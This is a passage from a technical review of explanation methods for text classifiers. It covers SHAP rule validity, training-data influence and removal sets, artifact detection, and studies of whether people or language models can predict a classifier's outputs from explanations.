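Sharpness helps identify uninformative rules. For example, if all scores lie between −1 and 1, a rule that predicts a score in that range is always valid, but its sharpness is 0.

Zhou and colleagues applied the measures to SHAP scores for a RoBERTa classifier with 95.6% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In one positive review, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude that highly positive words have high scores and that stop words, such as "for" and "the", hardly matter. The first conclusion can be written as the rule that every word at least as positive as "memorable" scores 0.48 or more. This rule covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%.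 Lowering the minimum score to −0.01 raises validity to 90.4% but cuts sharpness to 28.6%. If the second conclusion is taken to mean that stop words score between −0.05 and 0.05, it holds for 64% of them.

The 3.1% is low partly because the rule takes the highest score in one sentence as the minimum for all the others, which few careful readers would do. The result for the wider range suggests that positive words seldom have clearly negative scores, so it is safer to generalise the direction of a score than its size.

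Whether reading more explanations helps depends on how the reader generalises from them. Zhou and colleagues simulated several strategies for generalising from 1, 10 or 30 randomly chosen sentences. One strategy takes the middle 90% of the scores observed for positive words and expects the scores of all positive words to fall in that range. Its average validity rose from 45% after one sentence to 75% after ten and 82% after thirty. Another assumes that stop words score between −0.05 and 0.05, and averages this range with the observed one. Its validity barely changed, from 58% after one sentence to 57% after thirty. A third gives every word its own range, which produced more than 500 rules from thirty sentences, too many to be a usable description of the model.

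The researchers then spent about three hours writing nine rules of their own, using 300 sentences. On 1,910 new sentences, the rules covered every word and had a validity of 89.4%, but their sharpness was only 26.2%, which means a randomly chosen score would fall in the predicted range about 74% of the time. Even a careful summary of these scores is therefore crude.

Some of the rules are still informative. Negation words such as "not" and "nothing" almost always had negative scores, whatever the sentiment of the word they modified. But in the invented classifier, "not" has a Shapley value of +0.65 in "not bad at all", so someone who had learned the usual pattern from other reviews would wrongly expect a negative score. Stop words tended to have positive scores. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that SHAP hides words, which can make a sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier rates ungrammatical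 sentences as more negative. A positive score for "the" may therefore reflect grammar rather than sentiment. The rules summarise SHAP scores, so any such fault in the scores also affects the rules.

The same measures can check claims about edits. Zhou and colleagues expected that negating a sentence would move the prediction to the other side of 0.5. When they used a language model to write the negations, this happened in only 30.4% of cases overall, and 56.2% for sentences of six words or fewer. The language model often negated a part that had nothing to do with sentiment, or failed to negate anything, as when it turned "Tailored to entertain!" into "No tails!", so the classifier was not necessarily wrong. Anyone who tests a claim by editing reviews automatically should read some of the edited reviews.

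A claim about a unit needs a similar check, using activations instead of scores. The check also needs sentences from more than one dataset, given what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

### Precedent and cause

When an explanation shows a similar training sentence with the same label, the similarity is evidence that the model represents the two texts alike, but not that the training sentence had much effect during training. An ordinary classifier doesn't look up its training sentences when it labels a review, so the sentence isn't a precedent in the way an earlier case is for a judge.

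The list also does not show which shared feature made the sentences similar. "The soup was not bad at all" shares the bigram "not bad" with "not bad at all", but also the phrase "at all" and a mild tone. A user can test these one at a time, for instance by deleting "at all" from the input and recalculating the similarity. If the similarity hardly falls, the phrase contributed little. A feature that accounts for the similarity may still have no effect on the logit, so a claim about the prediction also requires measuring how the logit changes when the feature is deleted.

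The shared feature can be something other than topic. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, inspected the nearest examples that several methods retrieve for language models trained to follow instructions. Some lists mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the date when the model's knowledge ends. The two kinds of example differ in topic, but neither involves carrying out an ordinary task.

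Schoenegger and Roth's main experiment compared 12 methods that rank training documents by gradients, internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. It covered seven language models and five text-generation tasks. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on embeddings. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. This test can overstate agreement because it fits a separate weight for each input and allows negative weights, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would appear to predict each other perfectly. The researchers note that results may differ for classification, but their experiment does not support presenting a nearest sentence as an influential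 one.

The passages that influence a prediction are also not always the relevant ones. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) searched the pretraining text of a model with eight billion parameters. Its gradient-based method was better than earlier ones at finding passages that affect the model's predictions, but a standard keyword search was still better at finding passages that state the relevant fact. As models improved, the influential passages were more often ones that stated the fact.

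Showing that particular sentences affected a prediction requires retraining. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a prediction. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate, with influence functions, how far removing each training example would move the predicted probability.
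2. Sort the examples by this estimate and add them to a set until the estimated total carries the prediction across 0.5.
3. Update the model's parameters as if the set were gone, recalculate the estimates, and search within the set for a smaller one. Repeat until no smaller set turns up.

Retraining without the set then tested whether the prediction really changed. The classifiers were all logistic regressions, for which influence estimates work well, and their features were either word counts or BERT's representations.

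| Data and features | Reviews with a set | Reviews whose prediction reversed | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word counts | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Tweets, word counts | 99% | 91% | 177 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90% | 68% | 569 |

Nearly all the sets for film reviews passed the retraining test when the classifier used word counts. About a quarter of the sets for tweets failed it when the classifier used BERT's representations, so the estimate alone isn't enough even in these favourable conditions. A typical set is also so large that a display of three influential sentences would show only a small part of it.

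Occasionally, removing a single training sentence can reverse a prediction. The classifier wrongly labelled "Manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer" as negative, but would not have done so without the negative training review "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". Yang and colleagues consider the resemblance between the two reviews superficial and suggest that people could use such cases to contest a decision.

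This result justifies the claim about removal, but it doesn't show that the training review is the only cause of the error, because many small changes can reverse a prediction close to 0.5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of training examples may each be enough to reverse the same prediction.

The claim that the model learned something from certain sentences is broader than either of these results because it concerns behaviour across many inputs. Testing it for "not bad" would mean removing the suspected sentences, retraining, and checking whether the classifier still handles the phrase correctly in new reviews. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each training sample affected an individual unit of a language model, such as a neuron, then runs a similar test by removing or adding samples during pretraining. A unit's top-activating sentences are only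 candidates for such a test, because a sentence can strongly activate a trained unit without having affected it during training.

None of the explanations establishes that a prediction is correct, so someone has to read the review to check. Nearest training sentences seem to come closest because they often carry labels from people, but those labels may match a wrong prediction, since the same internal representations determine both the neighbours and the prediction. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the influential review agreed with a wrong prediction.

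### Saliency and influence on the same predictions

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov compared attribution scores with influential training examples for sentiment classification on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. They trained BERT on 10,000 examples for each task and explained 50 sentiment predictions and 30 inference predictions. They computed the attribution scores by multiplying each word's embedding by its gradient, which preserves the sign.

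The first check of the influence estimates was to remove the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence and retrain the model. Average confidence in the original prediction fell by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for natural language inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and hardly changed it for natural language inference.

To compare attribution scores with training-example explanations, researchers deleted one word from each input, recalculated the influence of every training example, and measured how much of the top 0.1% most influential examples stayed the same. If the two methods agree, deleting the word with the most positive attribution score should change this set of examples the most.

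| Deleted word | Overlap, sentiment | Overlap, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most negative score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The expected pattern appeared for sentiment but not for inference. In a second test on sentiment, training examples containing the input's highest-scoring word tended to have more influence than those containing its other words. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods are largely consistent for sentiment, where the simpler attribution scores may be sufficient. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both methods use the loss on the same input. Deleting a word that strongly supports the prediction changes that loss and therefore every influence estimate. Both methods could also be wrong about what the model does, even when they agree.

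In the inference task, the model correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The word scores highlighted individual words. The most influential training pairs were not about managers, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words, as in "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". This suggests that the model relies on word overlap, which scores for individual words cannot show because it is a relation between the two sentences.

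Han and colleagues warn that finding such a pattern in influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. Results from Pezeshkpour and colleagues give reason to doubt that it is even necessary. When they applied their word-overlap test to plain influence functions, the top training examples had an average overlap of 0.43, barely above random choice, while a normalised version reached 0.55. They used only the model's last layer, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, finding no suspicious pattern in a list of influential examples doesn't show that the model is free of one.

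### Finding artifacts in the training data

An artifact is a correlation between a feature and a label that exists in the training data but not in the task itself. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested which explanations reveal artifacts in four tasks, including tasks that used film reviews from IMDb, tweets labelled for hate speech, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They also proposed training-feature attribution, which retrieves influential training examples and then scores the words inside them.

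| Artifact | Scores on the input | Influential examples | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ratings in film reviews | Found | Missed | Found |
| Word overlap in inference | Missed | Found | Found |
| Punctuation and certain words in tweets | Found | Missed | Found |
| Form of the question in BoolQ | Missed | Found | Found |

The researchers trained BERT to classify sentiment on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating, such as "8/10". Deleting the rating reversed 9% of predictions, and subtracting it from 10 reversed 34%, so the model was using the number. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five words that each method ranked highest. This happened in 78% of reviews for integrated gradients on the input, 64% for plain gradients, and 0% for influential examples alone.

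That 0% probably makes examples look weaker than they are. The researchers gave every word in an influential review equal importance to get a list of words from whole reviews, which favours common words. A person reading the same reviews might notice that many end with a rating. The combined method's advantage is also less general than it appears in the table. Its six versions succeeded for between 48% and 99% of reviews, and two of them did worse than integrated gradients alone.

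The researchers read the influential tweets in the hate speech data and saw nothing unusual. Attribution scores on misclassified tweets highlighted "you", "@" and several punctuation marks, and the combined method added "white", "trash" and "!". Hiding "white" reversed 33.3% of predictions on tweets that contained it, and hiding "!" reversed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

BoolQ gave the opposite result. The most influential examples for a misclassified question often had the same form, such as "Is X the same as Y?", which scores for individual words would not reveal. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded these questions as "Is X and Y the same?", which keeps the correct answer the same, 10% of predictions changed. When they used "Is X different from Y?", which reverses the correct answer, only 23% of predictions changed.

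Across the four tasks, attribution scores on the input revealed artifacts that consist of particular words or symbols, while influential training examples revealed those that consist of a form or a relation. This division is plausible, but it rests on one case study per artifact, and the researchers themselves judged whether an artifact had been found. They also knew about two of the artifacts beforehand and chose test examples that contained them. They call the need for such a test set the biggest caveat to their approach.

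The edits to the film reviews showed that the model used the ratings, but not where it had learned to use them. BERT may have already learned to associate "8/10" with praise from the large amount of text it was trained on earlier. To find out, someone would have to remove the ratings from the 5,000 training reviews, retrain the classifier, and see whether changing a rating still reverses its predictions.

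## Which explanations people prefer and which help them predict the model

Crowdworkers who compared explanations of tweet classifications liked LIME best, but LIME's scores hardly changed students' accuracy at predicting a film review classifier.

### Choosing between two explanations

Jeyakumar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare explanations for four neural networks, which classified images, tweets, spoken words and heartbeat recordings. For each question, workers saw an input, the network's prediction and explanations from two different methods, then chose the better explanation. After removing people who answered too quickly or failed the check questions, the researchers had 4,970 choices by 455 people.

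People compared four explanation methods on the tweets: LIME, SHAP, Anchor, and ExMatchina, which shows the nearest training tweets. Anchor looks for a few words that make the prediction very likely to stay the same when other words change. Each method was paired with the others equally often, so people would choose a method of average appeal in 50% of its comparisons. The image study also included two methods that draw heatmaps.

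| Method | Comparisons won, tweets | Comparisons won, images |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 70.4% | 47.7% |
| SHAP | 59.9% | 33.7% |
| Nearest training examples | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| Anchor | 25.8% | 38.9% |

The 95% intervals extend at most 4.5 points either side, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal between tweets and images. Nearest examples also won 70.9% of their comparisons for spoken words and 84.8% for heartbeats. Sentiment was the only task where they lost more often than they won.

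The 43.7% probably overstates their popularity, because a third of their comparisons on tweets were against the unpopular Anchor. If they beat Anchor 74.2% of the time, the average for its opponents, they won only about 28% of their comparisons with LIME and SHAP.

Jeyakumar and colleagues attribute the result partly to the quality of the examples. The nearest training image usually showed the same kind of object at a similar size and angle, while the nearest tweets could look unrelated to the input. They also suggest that people liked LIME because its scores matched their own sense of the words and its display was easy to read. The display showed both the expected probabilities and the coloured words, so some of LIME's appeal may come from the design rather than the scores.

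An explanation of a model is not necessarily better because it matches people's intuitions. Jeyakumar and colleagues describe methods that highlight the sky in a picture of an airplane, where a person would prefer to see the airplane highlighted. If the network relies on the sky, ranking explanations by preference penalises the accurate one. Anchor may have lost votes for a similar reason. Its whole explanation of the positive label for "Cooking with my stepfather" was the word "with". Few readers would find this convincing, but the network could still have relied on that word. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that their results show which methods appeal to people without knowledge of machine learning, not which methods are better.

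Better-chosen examples might have helped more. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) argues that examples should be clear in meaning and representative of their class, not just close to the input. It also cites earlier research in which examples near the boundary between two classes often gave more insight than those closest to the input. These recommendations can conflict. For "not bad at all", a representative positive example would be plainly enthusiastic, while an example near the boundary would be another lukewarm compliment.

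### Testing students on a film review classifier

Hase and Bansal measured how well people could predict a model's output, rather than which explanations they preferred. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, since the explanations involved probabilities. Some students took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One dataset contained film review excerpts, and the other contained census records, which a model used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

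Each test used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, the prototype model, a "decision boundary" explanation that changes one word after another until the prediction reverses, and a composite of the other four.

The forward test had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
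3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The explained examples need to be separate from the test inputs because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME's display, for instance, included the predicted output. Step 2 provides a baseline, so that what students learned from seeing predictions alone isn't attributed to the explanations. However, no group went through the second round without explanations, so practice could account for part of any improvement.

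In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's outputs for the edited inputs twice, the second time with an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the edits changed the prediction, so students couldn't do well by always assuming it stayed the same.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The numbers in brackets are the 95% margins.

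| Explanation | Film reviews, both tests | Forward test, both datasets | Counterfactual test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (±9.58) | +5.70 (±9.05) | +5.25 (±10.59) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (±9.43) | +0.86 (±10.48) | +5.66 (±7.91) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (±9.67) | −2.64 (±9.59) | +9.53 (±8.55) |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (±13.25) | −0.92 (±11.87) | +2.48 (±11.62) |
| Composite | +3.80 (±11.09) | −2.07 (±8.51) | +7.36 (±9.38) |

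On film reviews, average accuracy before explanations was 62.67%, and no method changed it by a statistically significant amount. The result for LIME is compatible with anything from a loss of almost 9 points to a gain of more than 10, so these results don't show that the explanations were useless.

The gain of 9.53 points for prototypes in the counterfactual test is significant (p = .032), but it combines film reviews with income records, so it isn't a result for sentiment alone. Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons, ten by dataset and ten by type of test. If explanations had no effect, about one of the 20 would fall below the 5% threshold by chance. Two did, this one and a gain of 11.25 points for LIME on income records (p = .014). Neither would be significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons, which requires a p-value below .0025.

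Even if the gain is real, the example sentences may not have caused it, because students might have used only the word scores in the prototype display. The comparison also involves two different classifiers, because the prototype model produces its own explanations, though their accuracy on film reviews was similar (80.6% for the prototype model and 80.9% for the ordinary one).

One item shows how a prototype could help. The model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and still did after an edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. Counting LIME and prototypes together, 3 of 6 responses were correct before explanations and 5 of 6 were correct afterwards. LIME gave positive scores to "funny" and "moment", which the edit did not change. The prototype was "Murders by Numbers isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget",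 and its display marked "but" and "funny" as important. The prototype and the original sentence both have a complaint followed by a concession, and the edited version keeps that structure.

In another item, changing three words in "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" made the prediction negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after explanations, and no method improved on the earlier round. Each method failed in its own way:

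- LIME gave every word it listed a score below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91, so nothing suggested that three edits could reverse the prediction.
- Anchor's rule depended on "bittersweet", which the edit had removed, so it no longer applied.
- The prototype was a favourable comment on a director, with no words marked, and students had to guess what made it similar.

The edited sentence read "vibrant with devoid events", which no reviewer would write. Software produced the edits by replacing words with others that had similar embeddings, so the counterfactual results may not hold for edits a person would make.

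Memory may explain why prototypes seemed to help in the counterfactual test but not in the forward one. The counterfactual test showed the explanation next to the input, while the forward test required students to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, which some said was difficult.

The students rated LIME's explanations of film reviews highest, at an average of 4.78 out of 7, followed by the composite at 4.47 and prototypes at 4.45. Anchor and the decision boundary method both scored just under 3.9. The students' preference for LIME is consistent with the crowdworkers' choices, but LIME's estimated benefit on film reviews was under one point.

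Higher ratings did not go with better predictions either. In 640 responses on film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that a modest relationship is still possible, but these results give designers no evidence that choosing explanations by user ratings will lead them to the more useful ones.

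### Highlighting words in the test review

Word scores look much more helpful when people can see them while they make their predictions. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed crowdworkers film reviews with the 10 or 20 most important words highlighted and asked them to guess the output of a small neural network. Nguyen collected 8,100 judgements from 445 workers and included reviews the network had misclassified. As a baseline, some reviews had randomly chosen words highlighted.

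The table gives the workers' accuracy with ten highlighted words, averaged over positive and negative predictions.

| How the method chose the words | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 46.8% |
| LIME with 500 samples | 82.2% | 74.9% |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | 89.8% | 80.0% |
| Gradient | 90.6% | 77.4% |
| Deletion | 92.4% | 81.3% |

These differences are far larger than any in Hase and Bansal's study, but they measure how well workers could tell from the highlights what the network had already predicted. The highlighted words were the ones that most supported the predicted label, so a worker who saw "funniest" and "hilarious" highlighted could infer that the network had predicted positive, even in a review by a disappointed Steve Martin fan. Nguyen didn't test whether workers could then predict the network's output on reviews without highlights.

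The random baseline also probably exaggerates the benefit. Someone who ignored the highlights and judged each review's sentiment carefully should do well whenever the network was right. Workers who saw random highlights scored only 56.8% in those cases, so the random words may have misled them. A comparison group that saw reviews without highlights would have shown whether this happened.

The cases where the network was wrong are more informative, because a worker's own reading of the review then leads to the wrong answer. Deletion scores raised accuracy in these cases from 46.8% to 81.3%, so workers were using the words. Their accuracy also depended on the quality of the scores. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten words chosen by gradient with random ones, accuracy on the reviews that the network got right fell from 90.6% to 68.8%.

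A faithful explanation could still fail to help workers predict the network's label if the words made no sense to them. In one negative review that the network had labelled positive, the words with the highest deletion scores included "quentin" and "clint". The network had learned to associate these names with praise because of the particular reviews in its training set. Most workers guessed the network's label wrongly. Nguyen suggests adding influential training documents to such explanations.

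### Predicting a classifier and changing its output

People already have strong expectations about sentiment, so it is hard to tell what they have learned from an explanation. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using a different task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the study's two classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a BERT model, were right 87.8% and 89.8% of the time.

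The 173 participants, in seven groups of about 25, first guessed the classifier's prediction for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident in its prediction, without changing the experience the reviewer described. The classifier's output updated as they typed. In the 20 training reviews, highlighted words also showed the attribution scores. The 10 test reviews had no highlights, and one came after every two training reviews so that participants had less time to forget.

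For BERT, some groups saw local scores from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw global scores from a linear classifier trained to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The linear classifier's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of these reviews. One group also saw the 20 words that the linear classifier associated most strongly with each label.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Predictions guessed correctly | Fall in confidence at test (points) |
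|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own coefficients | 54.5% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Imitator's coefficients | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Imitator's coefficients and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. This held even for the linear classifier, whose coefficients describe it exactly, and even though participants could try as many edits as they liked. On average, they saw the classifier's output for 225 different texts.

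The differences between the methods were clearer in editing. The imitator's coefficients and word list together gave an estimated benefit of 14.3 points over no explanation, with a 95% interval from 8.7 to 19.9. Without the word list, the estimate was 5.0 points and the interval included zero. The evidence for the linear classifier's own coefficients is weaker than the paper suggests. Arora and colleagues describe the gain of about 3 points as significant at the 5% level in their text, but the interval in their results runs from −0.2 to 6.0, and their table marks the gain as significant only at the 10% level.

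Neither kind of local score improved editing in the test phase. Integrated gradients raised the share of reversed predictions from 15.0% to 23.6% while the highlights were visible, but the advantage disappeared once the highlights were removed. This is probably because a local score identifies the words that matter in one review, whereas a word list applies to every review. The group with the word list used words from it in around one in five edits, both in training and in the test phase.

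Participants who saw LIME's highlights made 67.2% of their first substitutions on the top fifth of highlighted words, a larger share than in any other group, so inattention doesn't explain LIME's poor result. Changing those words lowered the classifier's confidence less than changing the words that integrated gradients highlighted.

The group with the word list was the best at editing reviews to lower the classifier's confidence, but no better than the others at guessing its output. A person can lower the confidence by knowing a few words that the classifier associates with each label, but to predict the output they have to weigh those words against the rest of the review. A study that measures only simulatability can therefore miss something useful that people have learned.

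A sentiment version of the editing task would need a similar rule that edits keep the reviewer's opinion the same. Anyone could reverse most predictions by replacing "excellent" with "terrible", even without an explanation, so allowing such edits would make the task a worse test of what people know about the classifier.

### Comparing word scores with examples of sentence pairs

Few studies have compared word scores and examples on the same prediction test. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) did so for a model that measures the distance in meaning between two sentences. Participants used an explanation to predict whether the model rated a pair as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar.

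The researchers tested two kinds of word score. One scores each word separately, and the other also scores combinations, such as replacing "harp" with "keyboard". They also tested three kinds of example:

- An exemplar method picked typical sentences for each half of the pair separately and then paired them up in order.
- A simple analogy method looked for pairs of sentences that differed in the same way as the input pair.
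- The full analogy method also required that the model give the new pair a similar distance, and that the chosen pairs vary.

"A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" have a distance of 0.38. The full method's first analogy for this pair matched the keyboard sentence with "A guy is playing hackysack", at a distance of 0.40.

The 41 participants mostly had backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics. Each answered 30 questions, one for each of three explanations (out of five) on ten sentence pairs. Participants made significantly more accurate predictions with full analogies and with the word scores that included combinations than with the other three methods. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those first two methods.

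The result depends heavily on how the displays worked. With analogies, participants saw the model's output for each analogous pair, and the full method chose pairs whose outputs were close to the one participants had to predict, so copying those outputs would often give the right answer. The word scores also came with a prediction, from the simple model that produced them. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues say they have more evidence that participants used their own judgement with the analogies, but the test resembles Nguyen's more than Hase and Bansal's.

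The exemplar method was also a weak competitor because it chose sentences without accounting for how they related to each other, which is what participants had to judge. Its poor result shows that typical sentences are a bad explanation of a similarity model, but it doesn't show that they would be bad for a sentiment classifier, which takes one text at a time. Ten pairs are too few to show that the ranking would hold for other sentences. Scoring words separately did worst on the short pairs but came closest to the two leading methods on the long pairs.

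In their comments, some participants said they trusted the analogies more for giving more information, while others preferred the word scores for being short and precise. A couple wanted both so that they could check one against the other.

### Newer tests with people

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested people on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. The explanations showed concepts, which are themes that a method finds in the model's internal representations, and how much each concept contributed to the prediction. Participants first classified the texts themselves, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output. They also rated how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanation was.

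This design lacks both of Hase and Bansal's safeguards. The models were right on 80% to 90% of the chosen texts, so a participant could score in that range just by classifying each text correctly. The explanation also referred to the text being predicted, so its contributions could reveal the model's prediction. A high score is therefore weak evidence that people could predict the model on texts without explanations.

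### Language models in place of people

Some researchers now use software instead of human participants because it costs less and can cover many more methods. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained a small model, which they call an agent, to predict another model's outputs from the inputs and explanations a participant would see. On income records like those in Hase and Bansal's study, agents shown only 16 examples reached 94.2% accuracy with LIME, 89.2% with Anchor and 82.3% without explanations. People reached 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7% respectively.

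The order is the same, but the two sets of figures come from different tests. The agent received an explanation of the same record whose output it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal deliberately avoided in their forward test. The human figures also match Hase and Bansal's averages over both forward and counterfactual tests. Chen and colleagues left out prototypes and didn't use text, so the agreement is not evidence about using examples to explain sentiment classifiers. They intend agents to screen explanations before a user study, not to replace it, since an agent's accuracy measures how much information an explanation contains rather than how much of it a person can use.

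A related approach uses attribution scores to help train a second model and checks whether the scores make it better at reproducing the first. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies this approach, previously used for classification, to translation.

Large language models can take the place of human participants without special training. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave four of them prompts that described a classification task, usually with examples of the classifier's predictions and explanations of those examples. Each model then predicted the classifier's output on new texts, without seeing explanations for them. The datasets included film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts.

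For Qwen-3.5-9B, explanations based on concepts and on LIME scores produced statistically significant gains over the same prompts without explanations, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. Two other models gave similar results, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern.

This is probably because the language models can already do the classification task, so they judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier. On IMDb, their answers matched the reviews' true labels almost every time, whatever the prompt contained. The classifier was wrong on half of the test reviews, so a simulator that always gives the true label predicts its output correctly only about half the time. Explicitly telling the language models to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

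On several datasets, though, a simulator given only the task description and class names scored above 70%. To reach 70%, a simulator has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It can do this without any information about the classifier if the same texts mislead both models. A high score is therefore not evidence that an explanation worked unless the researchers subtract the simulator's score without it.

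One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the language model is given "Class_0" and "Class_1" instead of "negative" and "positive". But Poché and colleagues showed that a made-up explanation can then beat every real concept method just by naming the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a classifier of professions. The explanation only helped the language model match the hidden labels to the classes. The researchers recommend including such a baseline in any test with hidden class names, and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

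The format of an explanation can also affect its score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned attribution scores for a question-answering task into written explanations. Explanations that pointed to whole sentences improved simulatability much more than those that listed individual tokens, regardless of how many features they included. Sentences carry context that isolated words lack, so training sentences may help too. But training sentences come with labels, and in a test with hidden class names, even one enthusiastic review marked "Class_1" would reveal which class is positive. Training sentences could then beat word scores without teaching the simulator anything about how the classifier works.

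## Using training examples to explain why a puzzling word counts

In a classifier of Amazon reviews, the word "problems" can have a positive weight and the word "fit" a negative one. Both weights may describe the classifier correctly, but a reader who sees only the weights could easily conclude that the classifier has learned nonsense. Qu and colleagues tested whether text from the training set clears up this confusion.

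### Why a correct score can look wrong

Qu and colleagues explain each word by how reviewers use it. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". Buyers of car parts mention fit mostly when a part didn't fit, because fitting is a minimum requirement. The same word can also predict opposite sentiments for different products. "Minutes" predicts positive sentiment for automotive products, because reviewers praise their quick installation, and negative sentiment for pet products, because reviewers complain that they break quickly.

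The design of the classifiers makes such cases more likely. They use single words and drop stop words, and common lists of stop words include "no" and "not". Using one of these lists reduces "no problems" to "problems", which can then get a positive weight. That weight is useful on average but misleading in a review that complains about problems.

Words with a pleasant meaning are common in complaints. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, counted words in reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, research papers and five kinds of Amazon product. In every dataset, negative reviews had more positive words than negative ones. On average, only 11.3% of these positive words come directly after a negation, as in "not clean", so bigram scores would miss most of them. In negative reviews, a BERT classifier labelled 65.1% of the sentences with positive words as negative,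 which suggests that reviewers often reverse a positive word less directly, as in "nor is the food great". This figure is only a rough guide, because a sentence can also be negative for other reasons.

These counts help explain how "fit" gets into complaints, but not why its weight is negative, since positive words were still more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. A plausible further reason is that satisfied customers don't mention fit, but Qu and colleagues didn't test this separately.

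### Three tools, and how the phrases are mined

Qu and colleagues built three tools to explain a word's weight. One is the display of 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews that contain the word. Another is a pie chart of the label distribution, meaning the shares of positive and negative reviews among all the training reviews with the word. The last shows short phrases from the training set, which an algorithm finds separately for each label:

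1. Collect all the training reviews that have the label and contain the word.
2. In each review, start from the word and add neighbouring words to make longer phrases, with at most five words on either side.
3. Ask BART, a language model that can estimate whether one text follows from another, for the probability that each phrase conveys the label.
4. Keep the shortest phrase in the review with a probability above 0.8, if there is one.
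5. Across all reviews, choose the most frequent of these phrases. Then keep adding phrases that are frequent but differ in meaning from those already chosen.

Suppose a positive review contains "no more problems since March". BART might give "problems" a 0.05 probability of being positive, "more problems" 0.04 and "no more problems" 0.93 (these numbers are invented). The algorithm would keep "no more problems". Step 5 stops near copies, such as "no problems" and "no further problems", from filling the list. The display shows up to five phrases for each label, with three reviews for each phrase.

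The algorithm does not use the classifier whose weight it is meant to explain. BART selects phrases that sound clearly positive or negative, so they will usually make sense to a reader, whatever the reason for the word's weight. The algorithm also finds phrases for both labels. For "problems", it returns "no more problems" as positive and "problems with" as negative, and it could return the same two phrases if the weight had the opposite sign.

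### Testing the tools on 300 people

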